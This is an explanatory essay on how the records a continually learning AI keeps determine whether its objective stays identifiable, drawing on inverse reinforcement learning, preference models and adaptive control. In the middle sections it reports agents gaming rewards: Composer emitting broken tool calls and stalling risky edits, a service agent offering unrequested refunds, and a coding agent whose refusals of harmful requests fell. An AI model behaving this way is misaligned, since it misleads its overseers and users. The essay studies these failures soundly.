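# Which stored experiences keep a continually learning AI's objective identifiable

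## The question and the terms it needs

A continual learner is an AI system that keeps changing after its developer releases it. It may adjust its weights, the numbers in a neural network that are set during training, or write to a memory that it consults later. Most deployed systems do little of this. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice in deep learning, in which developers train a network and then deploy it with its weights fixed. A continual learner instead goes on learning from new data for as long as it runs, and because storage and computing time are finite, it can keep only part of what it has seen.

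The experiences a continually learning AI stores limit what anyone can later find out about its goal. People who want to infer what the system is pursuing, or to hold it to the goal they built it to pursue, have to work from examples of good and bad conduct, rewards, and past decisions and the reactions to them. Only some of these data distinguish one possible goal from another, and a learner with a small memory may throw away the ones that do. So the question is which experiences it has to store for its goal to stay recoverable.

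Deployment makes this harder than it would be in a laboratory. The inputs are whatever customers, colleagues or other programs send, and nobody selects them with the system's goal in mind. The learner's current policy (the rule by which it picks actions) also partly determines which situations and learning signals it encounters, as Meinert and colleagues point out. For example, an assistant that closes conversations quickly will see fewer of the follow-up questions that would have shown it closed them too soon.

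Suppose an online marketplace uses an AI agent to answer its sellers. The marketplace wants fast answers, but it also wants the agent to confirm a seller's identity before changing the bank account that receives the seller's money. The reward signal mainly measures the time to close a ticket. In March the agent handles 2,000 tickets about shipping labels and invoices, and none about changing a bank account. It gets faster, partly by asking fewer questions. In April someone asks to change an account. Whether the agent still asks for identification depends on how far its tendency to ask fewer questions has generalized to other requests, and on whether it kept experiences from before March that counteract this tendency. If it trains only on its latest 2,000 tickets, it has no such experiences to train on.

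This is recency drift, the movement of a learner's behaviour or objective towards whatever its latest inputs reward. It can happen without an attacker or faulty data, since all the March tickets could be genuine and correctly scored. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. A service agent's memory links refunds with good ratings, and the agent begins to offer refunds that customers never asked for.

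### Objectives, and the records that determine them

An objective is the reward function, cost function or preference ordering that training pushes a system's behaviour towards, or the one that best explains that behaviour. The two can differ. For example, the marketplace's written reward may mention only speed while the agent, because of earlier training, still acts as if identity checks mattered.

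An objective is identifiable when the available data fit only one candidate, up to differences that change no behaviour. In a toy version of the marketplace, let the agent's score on a ticket be a·m + b·c. Here m is the number of minutes it saves, c is 1 if it checks identity on a request that calls for a check and 0 otherwise, and a and b are the unknown weights on speed and checking. On all 2,000 March tickets c is 0, so they carry no information about b. The values b = 0 and b = 50 fit equally well, and another 2,000 shipping-label tickets would not separate them. A single April ticket would show that b is larger than a if the check takes a minute and making it still gives the higher score. Multiplying both a and b by ten would leave every choice the same, so the definition ignores that difference. Other forms of reward ambiguity are harder to remove.

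A retention rule specifies which data points a system stores, replaces or deletes when memory is limited. "Keep the latest 2,000 tickets" is a bad retention rule in this example because it deletes any old tickets that would have determined b to make room for new ones that don't.

Engineers and machine-learning researchers use different names for the store of experiences, and they built their stores for different purposes. In adaptive control, a controller estimates unknown properties of a machine while steering it. One method, called concurrent learning, keeps a history stack, which is a small set of recorded data points that the controller trains on alongside current measurements. Together, the recorded points are meant to determine the unknown parameters, which requires at least as many linearly independent points as there are parameters (the rank condition).

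A replay buffer is the store of past examples that a machine-learning system mixes into later training, usually to stop it forgetting. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) used a typical buffer of 500 examples, with 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. All 500 were shuffled into the 5,000 training examples of each new task. A buffer of that size is not guaranteed to determine an objective. Five hundred examples can all leave the same parameter undetermined, while a history stack for a two-parameter problem could determine both parameters with two well-chosen points.

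### Keeping skills, keeping behaviour, keeping the objective determinable

Research on continual learning developed around the problem of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task damages an ability it had already learned. The goal is to preserve skills, and researchers check this by rerunning the old tests.

Preserving a model's behaviour is a separate goal from preserving its skills, because a model can still write code well after it has stopped refusing to write malware. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned two open language models on code generation, German-language summarisation and science questions, one after another, in all six possible orders. Training on the tasks alone raised both models' attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies). The rate fell below its starting level when replay trained the models on the stored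 answers and also held their outputs close to the original model's. This replay also made the models refuse more harmless requests, by an amount that varied with the model and the test. Task scores stayed similar throughout, so they would not have revealed either change.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) formally distinguishes continual safety alignment from ordinary continual learning. Ordinary continual learning minimises the loss on new tasks while preventing the model from forgetting old ones. Continual safety alignment also requires a measure of the model's drift from its aligned starting point to stay under a set tolerance at every step of training.

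An assistant's behaviour sometimes has to change, though, because regulations, company policies and people's views of what an assistant should do change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, therefore distinguishes continual alignment, where the target itself moves, from ordinary continual fine-tuning. The survey's formula for the training loss has one term for current preferences and another that anchors the model to earlier, validated policies. Somebody has to choose the coefficient that sets how much the earlier policies count.

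Keeping the objective determinable from records differs from preserving the agent's behaviour, because it is a property of the records and only indirectly of the model. The marketplace's agent might still check identities perfectly in April after the operator has deleted every ticket that shows it doing so. The remaining tickets could not then establish that checking was ever part of the objective. Or the operator might keep an excellent archive that the agent never trains on, so the objective stays recoverable while the agent drifts away from it. The two goals become connected when the objective legitimately changes. If an agent refuses fewer requests in June than in January, it may have drifted or it may be following a new policy, and its June behaviour looks the same either way. Dated records of what people approved can distinguish the two.

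### Learning in weights and learning in text

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, has a definition that covers both ways in which a deployed system can learn:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

θ stands for the model's weights, s for what the agent stores outside them (memories, or saved procedures known as skills), e for the experience available at step n, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes in θ or s. Learning in weights changes θ, while learning in stored text changes only s. The agent later loads the relevant part of s into its context, the text the model reads when it answers.

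People can read, date, correct or delete a note in a file. A weight update spreads the effect of each example across weights the model also uses for everything else, so there is no simple way to remove what it learned on one day. Not all memories stored outside the weights are readable, though, because some research systems keep them as neural activations.

Text learning is the common kind in late 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork both have memory and skill workflows, and all seventeen agent set-ups in the *Continual Learning Exam* run with frozen weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version in public beta. The memories are ordinary files that several agents can share. A log records which agent and session made each change, and developers can roll a store back to an earlier version or redact it. Anthropic's *New in Claude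 Managed Agents* (2026) adds a scheduled process called dreaming, which goes over past sessions and reorganises the memories. Developers can review its changes first or let them take effect automatically.

Learning in weights after release is rarer. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described deployed language models as largely static, and presented its method for integrating new knowledge, a "sleep" phase, as research. Cursor's coding model Composer is a commercial exception. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression.

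With either kind of learning, newer experience can displace what was learned earlier. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight updating methods on one 8-billion-parameter model as it moved from tool use to financial questions to biology. A method that rewrites only the model's instructions gained almost 40% on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain once the biology stage had begun. A weight-based method that trains the model to stay near its own earlier outputs finished with all three scores at or above where they had started. These results cover only skills in one small model, so they don't settle which kind of learning better preserves an objective. But they are evidence against assuming that learning stored as text is more stable because the model's weights stay fixed.

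### Who chooses the training data

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, sets out the main argument that learning after release can change a system's goals. The argument concerns control over data. Before release, a company can inspect its training environments, remove those that reward bad conduct, and make sure that enough of the mix concerns alignment. After release, the system learns from whatever data the job supplies. Deployment then amounts to another round of training whose objective is to do well at the job, and the system should come to resemble the kind of agent that scores well on that objective.

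The essay supports this partly by analogy with people. Workers whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulation. The argument requires only some jobs to have bad incentives, but it also requires that what a system learns on the job spreads beyond the job. For that, the essay relies on how poorly researchers can predict what language models will generalise from narrow training.

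Shao and colleagues had a coding agent distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, then gave it harmful coding requests. With the strategies in its context, the agent refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, even though nobody had added anything about harmful requests to its experience. They list limited control over data as one difference between self-evolving agents and ordinary fine-tuning, where a developer could add safety examples to the training set.

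Composer had the same problem, in part because of a retention rule. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model had made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Discarded examples carried no penalty, so Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping those examples and scoring them as failures. Later the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

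Both cases also show that "losing control of the data" is somewhat overstated. Cursor chose the filter and the reward and could repair both, although it did not choose what its users asked for. Jackson and colleagues go further, arguing that live users make cheating harder to sustain than a simulated benchmark does, so that each attempted hack becomes something like a bug report. That seems right for conduct that users encounter. Live users offer little protection in the case of the marketplace agent in March, when no seller asks to change a bank account and so nobody is in a position to complain.

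The standard reply to the argument, which *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also makes, is that the damage depends on what sort of updates a system makes. Updates are bounded if they cannot carry the system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and legible if a person or a monitoring program can read them. If updates are both, a developer can filter what the agent has retained, look for worrying changes of goal, and remove the memories if behaviour diverges too far. This remedy suits the coding agent that stopped refusing, because its weights never changed and removing the strategies from its context would restore the original agent. For systems that do learn in weights, the essay suggests a small amount of further character training (training in the dispositions the developer wants) before each day's redeployment.

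How reassuring this is depends partly on competition. According to the essay, if systems with unbounded updates turn out to be much more capable, open-source developers are likely to release them and commercial developers are likely to feel pressure to follow. Some work may need such systems. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that inventing whole new fields of knowledge cannot happen through the context window alone. Storing what an agent learns as text also has a weakness, because an agent whose learning sits in ordinary files is easy to copy, including its goals. Testing gets harder too, even when every update is readable, because an evaluator would have to imitate months of accumulated memory before release. Chan makes a related point in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a 2026 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that many evaluation and alignment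 techniques assume a single static base model.

A memory file can be readable and still leave the objective unidentifiable. It might hold 300 clear notes on closing tickets quickly and, like the March tickets, leave open how much identity checks matter. A reader could see what the agent had stored, but could notice what was missing only if they already knew which distinctions the objective depends on.

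### Three fields that have mostly worked apart

Adaptive control has the most exact account of which distinctions stored data must cover. For a system with known features and unknown coefficients, there are proofs of when a set of recorded points is sufficient. Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, deals directly with objectives because it infers the reward or cost that would explain observed behaviour, though often from an existing dataset. Continual learning research has dealt the most with limited memory in neural networks, but has mostly examined which examples protect skills.

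Together, they suggest that the marketplace should keep the few tickets where speed conflicts with identity checks, however old they are, and discard most of the shipping labels. The proofs behind that advice cover simple models whose features can be written down in advance. A large language model has no agreed list of features, and extending the advice to one is a proposal that combines these separate literatures.

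## When data can determine an objective

The March tickets left the weight on identity checks undetermined because none of them called for a check. Even infinitely many records that cover a situation thoroughly can leave the objective undetermined. Inverse reinforcement learning has had this problem since its first papers, around 2000. Later work has established which parts of the ambiguity more varied data can remove and which parts no data can remove.

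### Why behaviour underdetermines reward

The theory models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. An observer sees the states and actions but not the rewards.

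Many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good, so a zero reward is consistent with anything an agent does. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number changes no choice. Neither does adding the same constant to every step, provided the process never ends. (If the agent could end it, a positive constant would pay it for carrying on.)

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and adds the discounted difference in potential to the reward for each step:

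R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Suppose the marketplace's agent can close a ticket at once, or ask for identification and close it one step later. Let the potential Φ be 5 in the state "identification requested" and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The new reward adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for asking, then subtracts 5 at the next step. Discounted back to the moment of asking, that deduction is also 4.5, so the two cancel. The agent therefore behaves exactly as before, even though the new reward function appears to favor asking for identification. The same cancellation happens along every path, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence.

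### Ambiguity that better experiments remove

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguished ambiguity that better experiments can remove from what they call representational ambiguity, which no data can remove. For rewards that depend only on the state, they proved that two reward functions produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment exactly when one is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. They regard this difference as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents, and remove it by convention, assigning 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best.

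The zero reward is another, harder case. An indifferent agent could behave in any way, so no number of experiments can rule out indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant.

Experimental ambiguity remains when two different rewards both fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. For example, suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y on the way is rewarding too, but less so. Moving the walls can settle this, but more observations in the same maze can't. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, then y is rewarding, and the distances indicate roughly how its reward compares with that of x.

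The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With observations of the agent in a single maze, the best method misestimated at least one square's reward by more than 5. With 25 mazes, each selected to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible, the largest error fell to 0.27. With 25 mazes drawn at random, the better of two sampling methods left an error of 0.97. Selected mazes reached that error after 16.

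Unlike this experimenter, the operator of a deployed system usually can't change the agent's environment to see what it does. A retention rule can only select from the situations that customers happen to bring.

### Two discount factors, or two environments

Amin and Singh's agent is perfectly optimal, so each of its choices shows only that the chosen action was at least as good as the others. An entropy-regularised agent reveals more about its objective because it receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. It therefore takes every action sometimes, and how much more often it takes the better ones depends on how much better they are.

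For agents like this, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described exactly which rewards fit an observed policy π:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and λ is the strength of the randomness bonus. The function v gives the agent's expected discounted total reward from each state onwards, including the bonus. Cao and colleagues proved that v can be any function, and each choice of v gives a different reward f under which the observed policy is optimal.

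Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves 10 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

These results also cover the "dynamic discrete choice" models that economists use, in which agents' choices look random because of private shocks to their payoffs. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that these agents and entropy-regularised agents produce identical data when the two are put on the same scale. Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. The formula above then becomes one equation per state for the unknown v, and these equations have a single solution. The recovered objective is only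 as accurate as the assumed rewards.

Cao and colleagues showed that a second set of observations can replace such an assumption. Two agents can have the same reward f but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each agent's policy then gives its own version of the formula for f, and setting the two versions equal produces a system of linear equations in the two unknown value functions. If the agents' situations differ enough for these equations to determine one of the value functions up to a constant, the reward is also determined up to a constant.

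The identification example shows why this works. Under the shaped reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 gained nothing by asking for identification needlessly. An agent with γ = 0.5 and the same shaped reward would still get 4.5 for asking but would lose only 2.5 from the later deduction, so it would gain 2 points and might start asking needlessly. The original reward would give it no such incentive, so behaviour at both discount factors distinguishes the two rewards.

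In a numerical test with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted a reward to one policy, with a discount factor of γ = 0.95. The fitted reward reproduced the policy almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. More of the same data would not have helped, because the method already had the exact policy and transition probabilities. When they added the policy for γ = 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller.

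### What the rank test checks

Whether two situations differ "enough" is hard to judge from the original condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the two blocks

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

side by side, where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. Then stack the results for all the actions. If there are |S| states, the reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1.

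The unknowns are the long-run values of each state to each of the two agents, so the matrix has 2|S| columns. Each row is an equation obtained by comparing how often the two agents take a given action in a given state. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can never reach 2|S|, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither agent's behaviour. A rank of 2|S| − 1 therefore means that the data determine the reward except for that constant.

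The smallest interesting case has two states and two actions, "stay" and "switch". If two agents share these transitions and have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix has rank 3, which passes the rank test. If both actions meant "stay", the rank would be 2. The agents' choices would then have no effect on where they ended up, so they would carry no information about how much the agents valued being there. Two discount factors are therefore not always sufficient, because the actions also have to lead to different states.

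The test uses only the environments and discount factors, so an operator could in principle run it before looking at any behaviour to find out whether a pair of situations is worth keeping records from. But the operator would need accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make a failing matrix appear to pass. Rolland and colleagues give a safety margin for this: the matrix's second-smallest singular value must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in the estimated transitions and |A| is the number of actions. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and errors up to 0.01, the threshold is about 0.03. Cao and colleagues warn that when the largest singular value is many times the second-smallest, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward.

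In some environments, no number of observed agents is enough to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues proved this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does, such as the weather or the stock market. In the marketplace, it could be the time of year. A reward bonus throughout December would not change any of the agent's decisions, so its behaviour could not show whether the bonus existed. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states and random shocks to productivity, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed.

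They could still identify the reward in that model by assuming it was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, remaining capital and new investment). With that assumption, the corresponding test passed and they recovered all three weights exactly. Adaptive control relies on the same kind of assumption. It helps only when the list of features is correct.

Rolland and colleagues mention that, instead of comparing two agents in two environments, an observer might watch a single agent adapt as its environment changes. This fits continual learners well, since a deployed system's records from before and after a change in its work could serve as the two sets of observations. However, the method requires the reward to have stayed the same throughout, which is in doubt when the learner may have drifted. If the earlier and later behaviour came from different rewards, often no single reward will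 satisfy the equations for both, so failing to find one would be a warning. That warning would be ambiguous, because an agent that had not finished adapting could produce the same result.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for that purpose. Most of the usual kinds of data are sufficient if someone wants the learned reward only to compute the best policy in the environment the data came from. For example, data that leave the reward ambiguous only up to potential shaping still determine the best policy, because potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

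The exception is comparisons made without any error. These show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much, and in an uncertain environment the agent needs to know the size of the difference to decide whether a good outcome is worth the risk of a bad one. Comparisons by people who sometimes make mistakes can carry more information if the mistakes follow a known pattern in which close calls go wrong more often, because the error rate then measures the size of the difference.

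The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome G half the time and outcome H the other half, and the data determine only its average reward, which is 0. Then G could be worth 1 and H −1, or G could be worth −10 and H 10. If the environment changes so that the action leads to G 90% of the time, its average reward becomes 0.8 in the first case and −8 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for many kinds of data, if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's dynamics differ from the old one's.

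Varied data can make transfer safe without identifying the reward completely. Rolland and colleagues showed that a reward fitted to two environments gives the best policy in a third exactly when observing an agent in the third would not have narrowed down the reward further. In their example, an agent moves on a grid while wind pushes it. Once they had observed agents under four wind patterns, observing more agents did not narrow down the reward further. The reward was still not fully identified, because the agent's actions don't affect the wind, but the fitted reward was good enough to train an optimal agent for a new wind pattern.

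I would expect a continual learner to need this kind of transfer often, because its work keeps changing.

 

The marketplace's uncertainty about identity checks began to matter only in April, when the operator could no longer collect the missing records.

All of these theorems also assume a known relation between reward and behaviour, such as perfect optimality or a specific form of randomness. In his thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that no such model of people will ever be completely right, and that outside very narrow domains neither this error nor the ambiguity about the reward will disappear entirely. A system that is still learning also fits the assumption poorly, since it has not yet settled on the best policy for its current situation.

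### What this means for retention

Each stored record rules out some candidate rewards, so deleting a record can enlarge the set of remaining candidates or leave it unchanged, but never shrink it. If the other records already rule out everything a given record does, the operator can delete it without making the objective less identifiable, although the record may still help average out noise.

Many records from one situation can therefore be less useful than a few from different ones. Ten thousand tickets from one environment give a precise estimate of the agent's policy there but do not constrain Cao and colleagues' function v. A modest number from a second environment, where delay does more harm or the same action has different consequences, can determine v. The records are useful for this only if they also describe the situation, including what else the agent could have done and what would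 probably have followed, because each equation needs this information as well as the agent's actions.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results to very general sets of states and actions. It shows that behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in cases the agent reaches with probability zero. If a retention rule deletes the only tickets about bank accounts, the reward for those cases becomes undetermined again.

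No retention rule removes the structural part of the ambiguity. An operator who stored every experience would still not know the units of the reward, the constant added to it, or how much the objective values a variable the AI can't affect, such as the season. Determining these requires an assumption or a different kind of data, such as a direct report of the reward in some state.

### A worked example with preferences

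Much of the evidence about what an AI system should do consists of people's choices between two options. The usual model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option i a utility uᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)))

Only differences in utility appear in the formula, so the utilities are identifiable up to an additive constant (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Researchers usually fix this constant by making the utilities sum to zero or by setting one of them to zero.

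Suppose the marketplace's reviewers compare four pieces of the agent's work. In A, the agent answers a shipping question in one minute, and in B, it answers the same question in ten. In C, it makes a change of bank account with an identity check, and in D, it makes the same change without one. The reviewers prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a difference in utility of 1. They prefer C to D 88% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 2.

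If the operator stores only the A-B and C-D comparisons, the utilities of (A, B, C, D) could be (1, 0, 5, 3) or (1, 0, −1, −3), since both fit the comparisons perfectly. Changing a bank account without a check (D) is better work than a quick answer about shipping under the first set of utilities, but the worst of the four under the second. The stored comparisons don't determine the offset between the two pairs, and a million more comparisons of A with B wouldn't either.

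Comparing B with C fixes this. If the reviewers prefer C to B 62% of the time, C's utility is 0.5 above B's, and the utilities become (1, 0, 0.5, −1.5). The model then predicts that reviewers would prefer A to D about 92% of the time, although nobody compared them. In general, the stored comparisons have to connect all the options, directly or through other options.

Connected sets of comparisons can still differ in how well they determine the utilities. This difference can be measured with the graph Laplacian, a matrix L built from the comparisons. Its diagonal entries count the comparisons that involve each option, and its other entries are minus the number of comparisons between each pair. For any change x to the utilities, xᵀLx is the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all the stored comparisons, so it measures how strongly the change would show up in the data. It is zero when x adds the same constant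 to every utility. The second-smallest eigenvalue of L gives this measure for the next hardest change to detect. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that this eigenvalue is positive whenever the comparisons connect all the options.

| Stored comparisons | Number stored | Second-smallest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| A-B and C-D, once each | 2 | 0 |
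| A-B and C-D, 1,000 times each | 2,000 | 0 |
| Chain: A-B, B-C, C-D | 3 | 0.586 |
| Star: A-B, B-C, B-D | 3 | 1 |
| Chain plus 1,000 more copies of A-B | 1,003 | 0.719 |
| Chain plus A-D | 4 | 2 |
| All six pairs, once each | 6 | 4 |

With three comparisons, the star determines the worst direction better than the chain. In the chain, the hardest change to detect moves A and B up together and C and D down, so it shows up mainly in the single B-C comparison. Adding a thousand more copies of A-B therefore barely helps, while adding one comparison of A with D more than triples the eigenvalue.

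The chain is better for some purposes. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) bounds the error for each pair of options with two terms, which depend on the second-smallest eigenvalue and the pair's "effective resistance". This is the resistance between the two options when every comparison is treated as a one-ohm resistor. From A to D it is 3 in the chain and 2 in the star, but from C to D it is 1 in the chain and 2 in the star. An operator who mostly cares whether checked account changes beat unchecked ones should keep the direct comparison. The bound is for large numbers of options, so with only four it helps show which comparisons matter but doesn't estimate the error. The precision also depends on how one-sided each comparison is, which the simple counts don't reflect.

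Each entry in the table has to stand for a batch of judgements, since one judgement can't show how large a difference is. Han and colleagues cite a classic result that finite estimates exist only if every option can be reached from every other by following wins. In a chain, each pair therefore needs at least one judgement in each direction. A retention rule that discarded minority judgements as noise would preserve the order of the options but lose how much better one is than another.

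The model can also be wrong. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of utilities reproduces their choices. Fang and colleagues list this among the model's main limitations. Storing more comparisons would make the misfit easier to see but would not produce an objective that fits.

Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't affect these comparisons, so the data can't determine that amount for any prompt. This doesn't matter for ranking answers to one prompt, but it does for deciding whether a careful answer to one request is worth more than a quick answer to another. Because one network scores all answers, the reward model still gives a difference between the two, but that difference depends on how the network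 generalises, which no stored comparison has tested.

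## How adaptive controllers choose which data to store

In the example of the four pieces of marketplace work, one eigenvalue measured how well the stored comparisons determined the reviewers' utilities. Adaptive controllers use a very similar number to decide which measurements to keep while a machine is running. Their problem is easier than the marketplace's because engineers often know from physics which features matter.

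### Learning from current data alone

Some agile aircraft start to rock from side to side when their wings stall unevenly, and nobody knows the forces exactly in advance. In model reference adaptive control, an engineer specifies how the aircraft should respond (the reference model), and the controller learns to cancel whatever makes the real aircraft respond differently. In the simplest version, this unknown part has the form

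Δ(x) = W*ᵀΦ(x)

Here x is the aircraft's state, Φ(x) is a list of m features that the engineer knows how to compute, and W* contains the unknown weights. The controller holds an estimate W, uses WᵀΦ(x) to cancel the unknown part, and keeps adjusting W. The standard adjustment uses only the present moment:

dW/dt = −Γ Φ(x) eᵀP

The tracking error e is the gap between the reference model and the aircraft, Γ sets the learning rate, and P is a fixed matrix from the stability analysis.

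This law can make the aircraft fly well without ever finding W*. At any moment it moves W only along the current features, because the squared prediction error on a single measurement curves in at most one direction of parameter space and is flat in all the others (Patil, 2026, *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow*). The adjustment is also proportional to the tracking error, so learning stops once the aircraft follows the reference model, whatever the weights are by then. Nezvadovitz (2017) points out in *Observer-Side Parameter Estimation for Adaptive Control* that the settled estimate will be accurate only if the path flown excited every mode of the model. Because of this, traditional adaptive controllers often improve little even when they track the same command repeatedly, as Chowdhary notes in his 2010 thesis, *Concurrent learning for convergence in adaptive control without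 persistency of excitation*.

To find the true weights from current data, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning that its incoming signals keep varying in every direction. Lekang and Lamperski (2022), in *Sufficient Conditions for Persistency of Excitation with Step and ReLU Activation Functions*, give the usual definition. There must be positive constants α₁, α₂ and T such that, for every starting time τ ≥ 0,

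α₁I ≤ ∫ Φ(x(t))Φ(x(t))ᵀ dt ≤ α₂I, integrating from τ to τ + T

The lower bound requires that, in every window of length T, changing any combination of the weights would change the predictions by at least some minimum amount. Suppose two features have the values 1 and e⁻ᵗ at time t. The integral's smallest eigenvalue is 0.023 over the first second, but less than one ten-billionth over the eleventh second, because the second feature has almost vanished. The signal is informative at the start but not persistently exciting, and a controller that hasn't learned the second weight by then will not learn it.

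Engineers would like to check the condition before switching the controller on, but it applies to signals inside the feedback loop, which depend on the unknown machine and on the controller's own adjustments. For linear machines, Boyd and Sastry (1986) solved this in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Parameter Convergence in Adaptive Control* by restating the condition in terms of the reference input, which the engineer chooses. The weights converge to their true values unless the input's spectrum is concentrated on fewer frequencies than there are unknowns. A sine wave counts as two frequencies, one positive and one negative, so a constant plus one sine wave is enough for three unknowns. With k frequencies and N unknowns, where k < N, the estimates only approach a set of dimension N − k and may keep changing within it.

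No such shortcut exists for nonlinear systems in general. Parikh, Kamalapurkar and Dixon (2015), in *Integral Concurrent Learning*, write that persistent excitation cannot be guaranteed beforehand for these systems and is hard to check while they run. The definition covers every future window, so a finite record can never confirm that the condition holds. Lekang and Lamperski observe that many papers assume the condition without explaining how to ensure it. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, warn that people often draw a false conclusion when they impose it on the reference input instead of on the features. The condition is also slightly stronger than some estimators need. *Necessary and sufficient regressor conditions for the global asymptotic stability* describes it as sufficient but not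 necessary for recursive least squares, which accumulates past data.

An engineer can force excitation by adding a probing signal to the controls. This uses energy, and the engineer can't freely program the inputs of some systems. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes a probing signal that fades to zero as the estimates converge, but more slowly than the estimator's remaining uncertainty. The marketplace could similarly send its agent made-up requests to change bank accounts, and it would have to keep sending them for as long as the agent learned only from current tickets.

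### Training on recorded points as well

Concurrent learning removes the need for endless excitation by adding a second term to the update:

dW/dt = −Γ Φ(x) eᵀP − Γ Σⱼ Φ(xⱼ) εⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the points in the history stack, and εⱼ = WᵀΦ(xⱼ) − Δ(xⱼ) is the current weights' prediction for stored point j minus the value the controller measured there. The controller recalculates every εⱼ as W changes, so an old point keeps correcting the weights until their prediction matches the measured value.

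Write W̃ = W − W* for the error in the weights. Since Δ(xⱼ) = W*ᵀΦ(xⱼ), each εⱼ equals W̃ᵀΦ(xⱼ), and the whole second term becomes −ΓΩW̃, where

Ω = Σⱼ Φ(xⱼ)Φ(xⱼ)ᵀ

is the information matrix. The convergence proof uses a function V that adds up the squared tracking error and the squared weight error, each suitably weighted. With one unknown force to learn, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −½eᵀQe − W̃ᵀΩW̃

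where Q is another fixed positive definite matrix. Without stored data there is no second term, so V can stop falling as soon as the tracking error is zero, however wrong the weights are. With stored data, V keeps falling until the weight error is also zero, provided that W̃ᵀΩW̃ is positive for every nonzero W̃.

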